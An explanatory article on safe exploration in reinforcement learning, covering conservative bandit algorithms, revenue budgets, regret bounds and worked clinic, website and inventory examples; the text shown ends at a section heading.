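# The cost of leaving a known safe region in reinforcement learning: how it is estimated and bounded

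## What leaving a safe region means and how its cost is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many applications, people already trust some way of acting and want to know how much the agent could lose by trying anything else.

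Suppose a clinic treats a common illness with a standard drug that cures half of the patients. Two newer drugs are available, and one of them may be better, but the clinic has records only for the standard drug. A program that always prescribes the standard drug performs acceptably but never improves. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a similar medical example, in which a doctor learns what a treatment does only by choosing it. If the clinic tries the newer drugs, some patients will therefore receive a drug that turns out to be worse. Research on safe exploration studies how large that loss can become and whether anyone can limit it beforehand.

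### Basic terms

As long as each patient is a new case, the clinic faces a bandit problem. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm chooses among A actions, called arms, over T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from a fixed distribution that depends only on that arm. It learns nothing about the arms it did not pick. In the clinic, the arms are drugs, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

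Treating a chronic illness is different because today's dose affects the patient's condition next month. Modelling this requires a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and also moves the agent to a new state. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the agent must then learn the value of an action in a given state, not just the value of the action. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the bandit as an MDP with a single state. The difference matters greatly for safety because a bad arm reduces the reward in only one round, while a bad action in an MDP can reduce it in many later rounds, or in all of them if the action leads to a trap, a state from which the agent never recovers.

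A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "raise the dose if blood pressure exceeds 150". A baseline policy is a trusted policy that the agent has before learning starts and can return to. In a bandit, it is one default arm, here the standard drug. More generally, the known safe region is the set of actions, policies or states that the agent may treat as safe before learning starts. Somebody has to supply this region. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

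Regret is the total reward lost over a run compared with always acting optimally. In a bandit with mean rewards μ(a) and best mean μ⋆, it equals

Tμ⋆ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best drug cures 60% of patients and the standard drug cures 50%, giving the standard drug to 100 patients adds 10 to the regret, the expected number of cures lost. For an MDP, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines regret as the gap in expected return between a policy and the optimal one. If an agent is learning, its total regret should grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, for instance like √T.

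The safety cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that measures harm or resource use and must stay below a limit. For the clinic, it could be a toxicity score. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) separate the two so that an agent cannot earn a high reward through harmful behaviour. They tolerate poor reward during learning but require the safety limit to hold in every episode.

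Finally, a confidence bound is an upper or lower estimate, computed from data, that holds with a stated high probability. Suppose one of the new drugs cured 60 of its first 100 patients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then places its true cure rate between about 46% and 74% with 95% confidence. After 10,000 patients, the margin shrinks from 14 percentage points to 1.4. With only 100 patients, the lower, pessimistic estimate of 46% does not show that the new drug matches the standard one, but the upper, optimistic estimate of 74% makes it well worth further trials. Many algorithms in this field use the optimistic estimate to choose what to explore and the pessimistic one to decide whether exploring it is allowed. An agent that uses confidence intervals in every round needs wider ones, since they must all hold at once.

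### Bounded exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and much cited statement of the idea, lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods either act at random part of the time or treat anything unexplored as promising, without accounting for danger. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, but such rules work only where few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them.

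Amodei and colleagues propose "bounded exploration", which lets an agent move freely within a safe part of the state space if it can recover from even the worst action there, or if the harm from that action is limited. A quadcopter far above the ground can try odd manoeuvres because a human or another policy has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can also predict whether an action would take it outside the safe states. Amodei and colleagues mention that "safe" could mean that every action is reversible, that the probability of a huge negative reward is small, or that a separate safety function stays within its constraints with high probability. A companion proposal relies on a trusted policy and allows a dive towards the ground as long as that policy can pull out in time.

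This research direction is described in one paragraph, without an algorithm or a bound. The paragraph doesn't explain how the safe region grows or what the agent forgoes by staying inside it. In later work, the agent calculates whether an action leads outside the region. In the method of Wendl and colleagues, it adds the safety cost accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the proposed action and then returning to the trusted policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent follows the trusted policy instead.

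Such arithmetic can't guarantee that a rescuer will act. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) treats testing self-driving cars on public roads as exploration that puts other road users at risk. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the human operator who was supposed to intervene was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US accident investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends as much on the rescuer as on the state. The quadcopter's altitude protects it only if somebody is ready to take over, and a proof that assumes a working fallback offers no protection when the fallback fails.

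### What counts as cost

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that researchers base the safety condition on either the reward or a separate constraint. This choice affects what they count.

Where the condition concerns reward, the natural cost is reward lost against the baseline. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, let the learner lose at most a fraction α of what the default arm, with mean reward μ₀, would have earned:

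μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t up to T.

With α = 0.1, the clinic's expected number of cures must never drop below 90% of what the standard drug would have achieved by then. The cautious learner's extra regret is measured against a learner without this condition, not against the baseline. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) analyzes this extra regret as a separate term, the "regret of safety".

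Where the condition is a separate limit, researchers count constraint violations, and the total depends on whether steps below the limit can offset steps above it. Suppose the limit is 5 per step and two steps cost 9 and 1. The average is 5, so the agent complies on average. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) adds up only the amounts above the limit, so the same two steps give a violation of 4. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also reject averages for applications such as planetary rovers, where a single violation may be catastrophic.

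Counting violations more strictly also requires the agent to know more at the start. The 2026 work on step-wise constraints allows violations during exploration and controls their sum, and it assumes only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows one. Vignola and colleagues want the expected cost to stay within the limit from the first episode, so they assume that prior knowledge already identifies at least one policy that meets the limit, with some slack, under every plausible model of the environment.

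The cost also includes time. Vignola and colleagues bound the number of episodes before their algorithm stops with a near-optimal policy. A learner may also have to play the default arm for many rounds before it is allowed to leave it.

The probability of catastrophe, such as the chance that an agent crashes on a given flight, is easy to confuse with the probability that the statistical guarantee fails, usually written δ. In the work of Vignola and colleagues, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When it holds, it limits the expected cost of each policy, so a single flight can still exceed the limit.

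Some methods avoid harm by having the agent ask for help. Wachi and colleagues assume an emergency stop that can return the agent to its starting state from anywhere, and their algorithm penalizes each use. They concede that human intervention can be expensive, for example in hazardous places. Amodei and colleagues had earlier worried that an agent might ask too often, or need answers faster than people can give them.

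A program can do better on one of these costs and worse on another. Suppose the standard drug cures 50% of patients, drug B 60% and drug C 20%, and the clinic treats 1,000 patients with α = 0.1. Two programs each give drug C to 50 patients before dropping it, and both eventually settle on drug B. The bold program starts with C. The cautious program first gives the standard drug to 300 patients, which builds a reserve, called a budget, of 15 expected cures above the 90% floor. Trying C then uses up 12.5 of them.

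| | Bold program | Cautious program | Standard drug only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cures among 1,000 patients | 580 | 550 | 500 |
| Regret | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Largest shortfall below the 90% floor | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds spent below the floor | 133 | 0 | 0 |

The bold program is better by regret but worse by the floor, since it runs below the floor until the 134th patient. Staying above the floor means 30 fewer cures. Both programs would pass a check of the final total alone, as the floor then stands at 450. Both also give 50 patients a drug worse than the standard one, because the reserve protects the clinic's running total but not the patients who get drug C. Wu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulation, where an earlier algorithm called Unbalanced MOSS performed very well on expected regret but broke their constraint in the early rounds.

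### Estimates, bounds and measurements

"The cost of exploring" can refer to three numbers, each obtained at a different time. Before a single departure, the agent can use the data it has so far to estimate what that departure might cost. The check that Wendl and colleagues run before each action is such an estimate. It is deliberately pessimistic, so it should usually exceed the true expected cost if the model's error bars are well calibrated.

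A bound on the whole run comes from a proof, which can be completed before the agent acts. One such bound is that regret grows no faster than √T with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee covers exactly the environments that meet the proof's assumptions.

An expected cost is an average over infinitely many trajectories, so experimenters can only approximate it. Vignola and colleagues average over a finite number of separate evaluation runs. If the limit is 10 and nine runs cost 5 each while one costs 50, the average is 9.5 and the policy passes. Regret is harder to measure because it requires knowing the best policy. Wu and colleagues could compute it because they had set the mean rewards of all five arms themselves. A real clinic could count the patients it cured, but it wouldn't know the mean reward of each treatment and so couldn't compute its regret.

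A bound has to cover the worst case, so a measured cost far below it does not refute it. Vignola and colleagues, for example, report that their method needs far fewer sampled models in practice than their theory requires. Observing no violations does not establish a guarantee either. After 300 independent episodes without a violation, a violation rate of 1% per episode is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% level.

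### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on regret is the most that a particular algorithm can lose in any environment of some class. Researchers prove it by analysing that algorithm. A lower bound states that, for any algorithm, the class contains an environment in which it loses at least a given amount. Researchers usually prove this by constructing environments so similar that no algorithm can tell them apart soon enough to avoid the loss.

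In the standard example, a bandit has A arms and is played for T rounds. Each arm gives a reward of 1 half of the time, except for one arm whose chance is higher by √(A/T). A learner that divides the rounds evenly tries each arm T/A times, and an average over T/A trials is typically off by about √(A/T), which is as large as the better arm's advantage. The learner therefore cannot reliably find that arm, and it loses about √(A/T) per round, or √(AT) in total. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a theorem that gives a minimum regret of √(AT)/24 for any algorithm, which is about 8 with 4 arms and 10,000 rounds. An algorithm whose upper bound on regret is also of order √(AT) is therefore near-optimal, because only the constant can be improved.

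A learner without any constraint suffers that loss too, so safety does not cause it. Proving that safety makes extra regret unavoidable requires a lower bound that holds for every algorithm obeying the safety condition and exceeds the regret that unconstrained algorithms achieve. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) treats the effect of the safety limit separately, using an example built to show how much regret the limit itself forces.

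*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives the most extreme result of this kind. Suppose an agent cannot use what it observes inside its known safe region to verify that any action outside is safe, and the best action inside is worse than the optimum by c per round. An algorithm that guarantees safety in every round can then never leave the region, and its regret over T rounds is at least cT. The same happens to a clinic that prescribes only proven drugs and learns nothing about drug B from patients on the standard drug. For as long as it operates, it cures on average one fewer patient in every ten than it would with drug B.

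Usually the learner can get some information about what lies outside the safe region, and the penalty is smaller. For bandits with fixed reward distributions, Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm incurs an additive penalty proportional to 1/α, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They also study an adversarial version, in which the rewards of the other arms may follow any sequence. For this version they prove an upper bound on their method's penalty that grows like 1/α², but no matching lower bound. The bound may be larger because the problem is harder, the algorithm is poor, or the analysis is loose. They leave this question open, so 1/α² may not be the smallest penalty achievable in that setting.

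## A website with a default design: exploring without losing too much revenue

Wu and colleagues motivate their rule with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small payment for every click on a landing page that its best engineers developed over several years. The manager suspects that another design would earn much more, but the company needs cash and cannot let revenue fall more than 10% below its present level at any time. Standard bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, before there are any earnings to cover the losses.

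If the manager showed new designs to only 10% of visitors, revenue would fall by no more than 10%, even if every new design earned nothing. But when two designs are almost equally good, the test would take a very long time to tell them apart, and a manager who stops it early may miss part of the possible gain. Wu and colleagues look for an algorithm that adjusts how much it experiments based on what it has earned so far.

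The known safe region here is a single arm, the default design. The company knows its mean reward, μ₀, from long use. The mean rewards of the other designs are unknown, except that they lie between 0 and 1. In this section, A is the number of these other designs.

### The budget

The budget is the amount by which the total expected reward after t rounds exceeds the floor of (1 − α)μ₀t:

Z_t = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) − (1 − α)μ₀t.

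The algorithm satisfies the constraint exactly when the budget never becomes negative. Each round with the default adds αμ₀ to the budget. Any other arm changes it by that arm's mean reward minus (1 − α)μ₀, so it reduces the budget only if it is worse than the default by more than the fraction α. Suppose the default design has a click rate of 0.5, the best alternative has a click rate of 0.6, and α = 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.45 per visitor.

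| Design | Mean reward | Change in budget per visitor | Regret per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.1 |
| Best alternative | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Slightly worse alternative | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Worthless alternative | 0 | −0.45 | 0.6 |

To show a worthless design once, the company must first show the default to nine visitors. Those nine rounds add 0.9 to the regret, because the best design would have earned 0.1 more in each, and showing the worthless design adds another 0.6. The total is 1.5, more than half of it due to the safety rule. In general, showing a worthless design once requires (1 − α)/α rounds of the default. With α = 0.01, that is 99 rounds, which add 9.9 to the regret. This is why the extra regret from the safety rule contains a factor of 1/α. The best design adds three times as much to the budget as the default does, so an algorithm that has identified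 it no longer has to show the default.

### Conservative UCB

An algorithm can't do this arithmetic directly, because it doesn't know the mean rewards of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues start from UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit algorithm that always plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and add a check on the budget. In round t, their Conservative UCB does the following:

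1. For each alternative, it takes the average reward from the n pulls so far and adds and subtracts a margin of √(ψ(n)/n) to get an upper and a lower estimate. The simplest choice is ψ(n) = 2 log(An³/δ). If the lower estimate is negative, the algorithm raises it to zero. For the default, both estimates equal μ₀.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper estimate as its candidate.
3. It computes a lower bound on the budget that would result from playing the candidate. For this it adds up the current lower estimates of all the arms it has played, once per pull, adds the candidate's lower estimate and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
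4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

An arm without any data has a lower estimate of zero, so the check counts its revenue as zero. In the example, the algorithm therefore plays the default for nine rounds and first experiments in round 10. Later it revalues old pulls with the newest estimates, so the calculated budget can rise when an arm turns out well.

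With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains its true mean in every round. The true budget is then at least as large as the calculated one, and a default round can only raise it, so the true budget never becomes negative.

This pessimism makes the algorithm play the default more often than it needs to. Suppose it tests only the best design, and the average reward it observes matches the true mean of 0.6. With four alternatives, δ = 1/10,000 and the simplest choice of ψ, the lower estimate stays at zero for about 140 pulls and needs about 3,100 to pass 0.45. At the worst point, the check requires a reserve that takes about 2,000 default rounds to earn, even though every pull of this design actually adds to the budget. Those rounds add about 200 to the regret. The margins are this wide partly because they allow for noise as strong as that of a normal distribution with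 variance 1, and clicks vary less than that.

### Saving up once or as needed

The manager could also save first and learn afterwards. Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst algorithm plays the default until its reserve can cover the worst loss that UCB could produce over the whole planning period, and then runs UCB without any check. That loss is of order √(AT), so the waiting time is of order √(AT)/(αμ₀). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reserve for four alternatives and 10,000 visitors is 200, which takes 4,000 default rounds to build and adds 400 to the regret. With a million visitors, the wait is 40,000 rounds. In the worst case, the safety rule multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

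Conservative UCB saves only when the check fails, and its penalty is a separate term. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the best mean reward and that of arm i, Δ₀ for the default's gap, and L for ψ(T). Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm obeys the constraint in every round and, for every T, has a regret of at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(A + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) Σ Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

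The first sum is over the alternatives with a positive gap and accounts for the ordinary loss from learning. The remaining terms, where the sum is over all A alternatives, account for the loss in the default rounds. In the worst case the total is of order √(ATL) + AL/(αμ₀), and standard UCB already has the √(ATL) term.

The proof bounds the number of default rounds by considering the last one. The check failed in that round, so the apparent losses on the alternatives must have exceeded the total contributed by earlier default rounds, at αμ₀ each. UCB pulls an inferior arm at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times, which limits these apparent losses and hence the number of default rounds. The penalty is small if the default is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly bad, because UCB then discards the bad arms quickly and each default round loses little revenue.

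### Why some penalty is unavoidable

The lower bound concerns any algorithm whose expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀T, whatever the mean rewards of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues show that for some choice of those means its expected regret is at least

max{ A/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(AT)/√(16e + 8) },

where e ≈ 2.718. They assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ must be at least max{1/(2√α), √(e + 1/2)} × √(A/T).

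Suppose a strict company has μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.001, A = 4 and T = 10,000. The default would earn 5,000 and the floor is 4,995, so the algorithm may lose 5 in expectation. In one world, all four alternatives have a mean of 0.3. In each of four other worlds, a different alternative has a mean of 0.7 instead. To keep its regret low in all four of these, an algorithm would have to pull every alternative more than 6.25 times on average in the first world. Those more than 25 pulls would lose 0.2 each, exceeding the allowance of 5. An algorithm that respects the floor must therefore pull some alternative too rarely. In the world where that alternative is the good one, never pulling it loses 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. The proof's bound is looser by a factor of about 13, giving a minimum regret of 155.

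The argument uses the constraint only in the last round, so a company that checked its revenue just once, at the end of the period, would face the same lower bound.

For the milder rule with α = 0.1, the safety term in the lower bound is only 1.6, while the term for ordinary learning is 28. The safety term is the larger one only when α is below about 0.0056. The theorem therefore shows that very strict rules add regret, but it doesn't show that a 10% allowance adds any over 10,000 rounds.

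### An unknown default and hostile rewards

If the company doesn't know μ₀, the algorithm estimates it like any other mean. A higher μ₀ would raise both the income from past default rounds and the revenue floor. When default rounds make up less than a fraction 1 − α of all rounds, the floor would rise more, so the algorithm cautiously uses the upper estimate of μ₀. When they make up more than that, their income alone meets the floor. Having to estimate μ₀ changes the constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7 but doesn't change the bound's order.

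In the adversarial version, the default gives a fixed reward μ₀ and the constraint applies to the rewards actually received, so the algorithm can compute its budget exactly. It follows an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm whenever the constraint would still hold after a reward of zero, and otherwise plays the default. After t rounds, the bandit algorithm may have lost about √(At), while the constraint allows a loss of αμ₀t. The allowed loss exceeds the possible loss after about A/(αμ₀)² rounds, and the proof counts every round up to that point as a complete loss, which produces the penalty of order 1/α².

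The problem is hard because a company must try a design to learn what it earns. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work showing that when a learner is told after each round what every action would have earned, it can keep its loss against the default constant with almost no increase in its regret against the best action. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) cites a 2025 result that comes close to this for bandits, with constant expected loss against the default and regret near √T under adversarial rewards. That result requires a default strategy that already plays every action with positive probability. A company that already shows each of its other designs occasionally is therefore in a much better starting position than Zonlex.

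### What the simulations measured

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a default with mean 0.5 and four alternatives with means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. In one experiment they fixed T at 10,000 and varied α from 0 to 1, and in the other they fixed α at 0.1 and varied T. They set δ = 1/T and averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point.

Conservative UCB's regret rose above UCB's as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, its average regret per round eventually came close to UCB's. Not knowing μ₀ made little difference, as expected from the theory. Unbalanced MOSS had low regret because it could explore below the floor early on, and it also needs to be given μ₀ in advance.

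The theorem gives only a loose bound on the loss for a run of this length. With these five means, 10,000 rounds and the simplest ψ, the bound is about 27,500. Wu and colleagues also give a sharper formula for ψ, which lowers it to about 6,500. An algorithm that never left the default would lose only 1,000. Even with the sharper formula, the bound drops below the loss from keeping the default only after roughly 75,000 rounds. For shorter runs, the evidence for exploring comes from the simulations. The bound describes how the loss grows with T and 1/α, but a company could not use it to budget for its first 10,000 visitors.

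### Designs that share features

Conservative UCB learns about each design separately, which is impractical for a site with thousands of possible pages. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe each combination of visitor and page with d numbers, called features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights, so a click on one page is also evidence about similar pages. The baseline is now a policy that may show different pages to different visitors, and the algorithm is given the baseline's expected reward in each round.

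The CLUCB algorithm maintains a set of weights that are plausible given the data. It picks the page that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then computes its total reward, including this page, under the least favourable weights, and shows the page only if that total stays above the floor.

The number of baseline rounds has a limit that doesn't depend on T. Suppose the algorithm has explored for m rounds and has lost at most c√m against the best policy, for some constant c. If the baseline trails the best policy by Δ₀ per round, the best policy gains Δ₀ + αμ₀ on the floor each round. The exploration has then changed the budget by at least

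(Δ₀ + αμ₀)m − c√m.

This expression is negative at first, falls to a minimum of −c²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), and then keeps rising. A reserve of that size is enough for any number of rounds. For a baseline of constant quality, Kazerouni and colleagues bound the additional regret at order d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), up to logarithms. If the algorithm must also learn the baseline's reward, they prove a weaker bound of order d²Δ₀/(αμ₀)².

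*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to separate arms, where c² is about A. The result largely restores the case for BudgetFirst. The earlier example needed 4,000 default rounds because the company saved for all 10,000 rounds of exploration, but the largest shortfall occurs early. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, a reserve of 4/(4 × 0.15), or about 6.7, is enough, and the company earns it in 133 default rounds. If it knows both μ₀ and Δ₀, it can save once and then explore freely with close to the lowest possible regret. Few companies will know Δ₀, because they would have to know how good the best design is before finding it. When Δ₀ is unknown, the paper uses a running check like that of Conservative UCB and obtains the same order of regret.

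They also prove a more precise lower bound, of order √(AT) + AΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), and match it up to logarithms. The 1/α term that Wu and colleagues derived agrees with it only if the default's gap is at least nine times αμ₀. Caution adds less regret when the default is close to the best arm. With αμ₀ = 0.05, four alternatives and a default 0.01 below the best arm, the older term, A/(αμ₀), is 80 and the new one is about 13.

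Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 arms with four features each and used the tenth-best arm as the baseline. In 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, CLUCB followed the baseline at first, and then its regret approached that of the unconstrained algorithm. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially for small α. CLUCB also had much lower regret in the first few rounds, because it played a decent arm while the unconstrained algorithm was trying very poor ones.

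### Less pessimistic accounting

Conservative UCB's extra regret could come from the constraint itself or from the algorithm's caution in checking it. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared the algorithm with a version that used the true means to check the budget. That version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. In their tests, then, the constraint itself added very little regret, and the loose lower estimates caused nearly all of the increase.

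Their algorithm adds up the rewards it has actually received and subtracts a margin for luck, instead of adding a separate lower estimate for every pull. Good and bad luck partly cancel in a sum, so this margin is often much smaller. When the favourite fails the check, the algorithm also looks for the most promising arm that passes, instead of immediately playing the default. It plays the default only if no such arm looks better. Wu and colleagues had suggested falling back on the arm with the highest lower estimate, but that arm's reward is usually well estimated already, so playing it provides little new information.

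Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten arms each, took the fourth-best arm as the default, and set α = 0.05 and T = 1,000,000. On the problem where their method had the smallest advantage, the new accounting alone reduced the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, the new choice of arm alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. They also used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people to simulate a system that learns a new user's taste, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline. Their method had less than half the regret of CLUCB. Their worst-case regret bound, however, is of the same order as the earlier one, so it barely reflects this improvement.

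Managers may also check revenue only periodically, so Garcelon and colleagues study a constraint that applies every N rounds. Before each experiment, their algorithm checks whether it could still reach the floor by playing the baseline until the next checkpoint. In the website example with N = 100, it could show a worthless design to the first ten visitors and the default to the other 90, and would end exactly at the floor of 45. The extra regret shrinks as N grows, and it disappears from their bound once N is large enough.

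This is compatible with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which holds even if revenue is checked only once, at the end. Over a long enough period, the ordinary regret √(AT) exceeds the safety term A/(αμ₀), which then no longer matters. But if the checks can come at arbitrary times, the algorithm must meet the revenue constraint in every round, so it gains nothing from being checked less often.

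### Expected revenue and money in the bank

Most of these guarantees set a minimum for expected revenue, but a company pays its bills from actual revenue. Even if Zonlex never changed its page, bad luck could push its clicks below 90% of the expected number. With a click rate of 0.5, a shortfall of two standard deviations is more than 10% of the expected clicks until about 400 visitors have come, after which bad luck alone rarely pushes clicks below the 90% minimum.

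Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require the total reward received to stay above (1 − α)μ₀t in every round, with certainty, not just with high probability. Their method, GenCB, can wrap any standard bandit algorithm. It lets that algorithm choose an arm only if the total would stay above this threshold even if the next reward were zero. Otherwise it plays the default.

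Such certainty requires a stronger assumption about the default. Du and colleagues assume that it yields a known constant reward, like a bank deposit, or at least a reward within a known range above zero. A website can't meet this condition for each visitor. If the first visitor doesn't click, which happens half the time in the example, the company falls below the floor without experimenting at all.

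Under their assumption, the expected regret exceeds that of the underlying algorithm by Δ₀ times a constant that doesn't depend on T. They contrast this with the earlier bounds, which contain the failure probability δ. Researchers commonly set δ = 1/T, which makes CLUCB's penalty, described as constant, also grow with the logarithm of T.

Du and colleagues ran tests with 24, 72 and 144 alternatives, with means evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, and a default with a mean of 0.7. GenCB had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB. It plays the default less often because it checks the money actually received instead of lower-bound estimates. After the initial phase, its extra regret over plain UCB stayed constant.

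Du and colleagues also consider investors who care about fluctuations as well as returns. The constraint then applies to the average reward multiplied by a weight, minus the variance of the rewards. Returning to the default can do harm in this setting, because switching between a steady payoff and a different one adds variance. They therefore have to assume that the default's allowance is large enough to outweigh this effect.

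### When the default teaches nothing, or isn't available

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show a user two items and learn only which one the user prefers. Fine-tuning language models from human preferences uses the same kind of feedback. Each item's score is its probability of beating the best item available. The constraint counts the better of the two items shown, and the total score must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's.

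CLUCB's safety test can fail badly in this setting because comparisons measure differences in quality but never its overall level. A lower bound on total quality may therefore stay loose no matter how much data is collected. Deb and colleagues show that the algorithm's regret can then grow in proportion to T, even if it is given the baseline's exact quality. Their own test uses only differences in quality.

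The fallback also has to change, because users choose at random when the baseline item is shown against itself, and the system learns nothing. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with whichever promising item would be most informative. This pair is safe because only its better item counts, so the system can keep learning while it rebuilds its budget, although the user may still see one poor item. For linear utilities, they prove that the extra regret doesn't grow with T. In their simulations, the constraint held in every round, while the unconstrained algorithms broke it early in nearly all settings.

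*SHPRR* (2026) removes the fallback by making the baseline a reference value that the agent can't play. The agent starts with a fixed allowance for its total shortfall against that value. Only arms with rewards above the baseline can replenish the allowance, so an agent that begins with several bad arms has no safe way to recover.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead apply the constraint to each round separately, so every action must earn at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would earn in that round. Nine rounds with the default design would then not make up for one round with a worthless design, and an algorithm could leave the default only for designs whose features already show them to be good enough.

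When the algorithm can save budget for later rounds, the budget argument also depends on the default adding αμ₀ to the budget each time the algorithm plays it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this can fail in an MDP, where returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately.

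## An inventory manager with a trusted ordering rule: when departures have lasting effects

In an MDP, how much the baseline earns depends on the state in which the agent returns to it. Bandits don't have this complication, because earlier choices don't affect the default arm's reward, so strategies designed for them may not carry over to reinforcement learning as Wu and colleagues expected.

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon and three colleagues test their method on a shop that holds up to six units of one product. Each month the manager checks the stock and decides how much to order. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 for each unit on the shelf after the delivery, and each sale brings in 8. The baseline policy is to refill the stock to four units whenever it is below four.

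Demand is random in their version, but suppose customers want exactly three units every month. The manager then starts each month with one unit, orders three, pays 10 for the order and 4 for storage, and takes in 24, for a profit of 10. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 9 a month, so each baseline month adds 1 to the budget. After two months, the manager tries a month without an order.

| Month | Action | Stock before ordering | Profit | Budget afterwards |
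|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Baseline | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | No order | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | Baseline | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | Baseline | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A bandit algorithm's check would approve the experiment, because the budget exactly covers the loss in month 3. The total still falls below the floor in month 4, when the manager is following the trusted rule again but has to refill an empty shelf. The known safe region is therefore the baseline policy followed from the start, and switching to it halfway through does not guarantee that the total stays above the floor.

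### Four candidate conditions

To define "never much worse than the baseline" in an MDP, Garcelon and colleagues use two standard quantities, a policy's gain and its bias. The gain is the policy's average reward per step in the long run. The bias is the extra reward, positive or negative, that it collects because of the state it starts in. In the example with steady demand, the baseline's gain is 10. Starting with an empty shelf lowers its total reward by 2, and starting with a full shelf raises it by 12. The span of the bias is the difference between the best and worst starting states, here 14.

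One possible condition requires the gains of the policies used so far to add up to at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline's gain would give. But a gain is a long-run average, and the agent may follow a policy for only a few steps. A manager could keep switching between excellent ordering rules, pay for restocking each time, and never stay with one long enough to profit from it.

A condition that compares the rewards actually received is too strict, since even the optimal policy can fall short after a few unlucky months. To allow for luck, the condition would have to permit a shortfall that grows like √t.

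The researchers also considered the expected reward averaged over every way the learning process could have gone. This average accounts for the states that exploration leads to, but the agent experiences only one run. To estimate the average, it would have to build a model of the environment and simulate its own learning in it, and the estimate's error would grow with time.

They settled on a condition that treats the policies actually used so far, π₁ to π_t, as a fixed sequence:

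E[r₁ + … + r_t | π₁, …, π_t] ≥ (1 − α) E[r₁ + … + r_t | π₀], for every t.

Here π₀ is the baseline, and both sides start from the same initial state. The left side is what the sequence would earn on average if the agent repeated it, so luck with the rewards doesn't affect it, just as in the bandit condition. The agent chooses its policies based on random data, so the condition can hold only with high probability.

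### Evaluating a policy before running it

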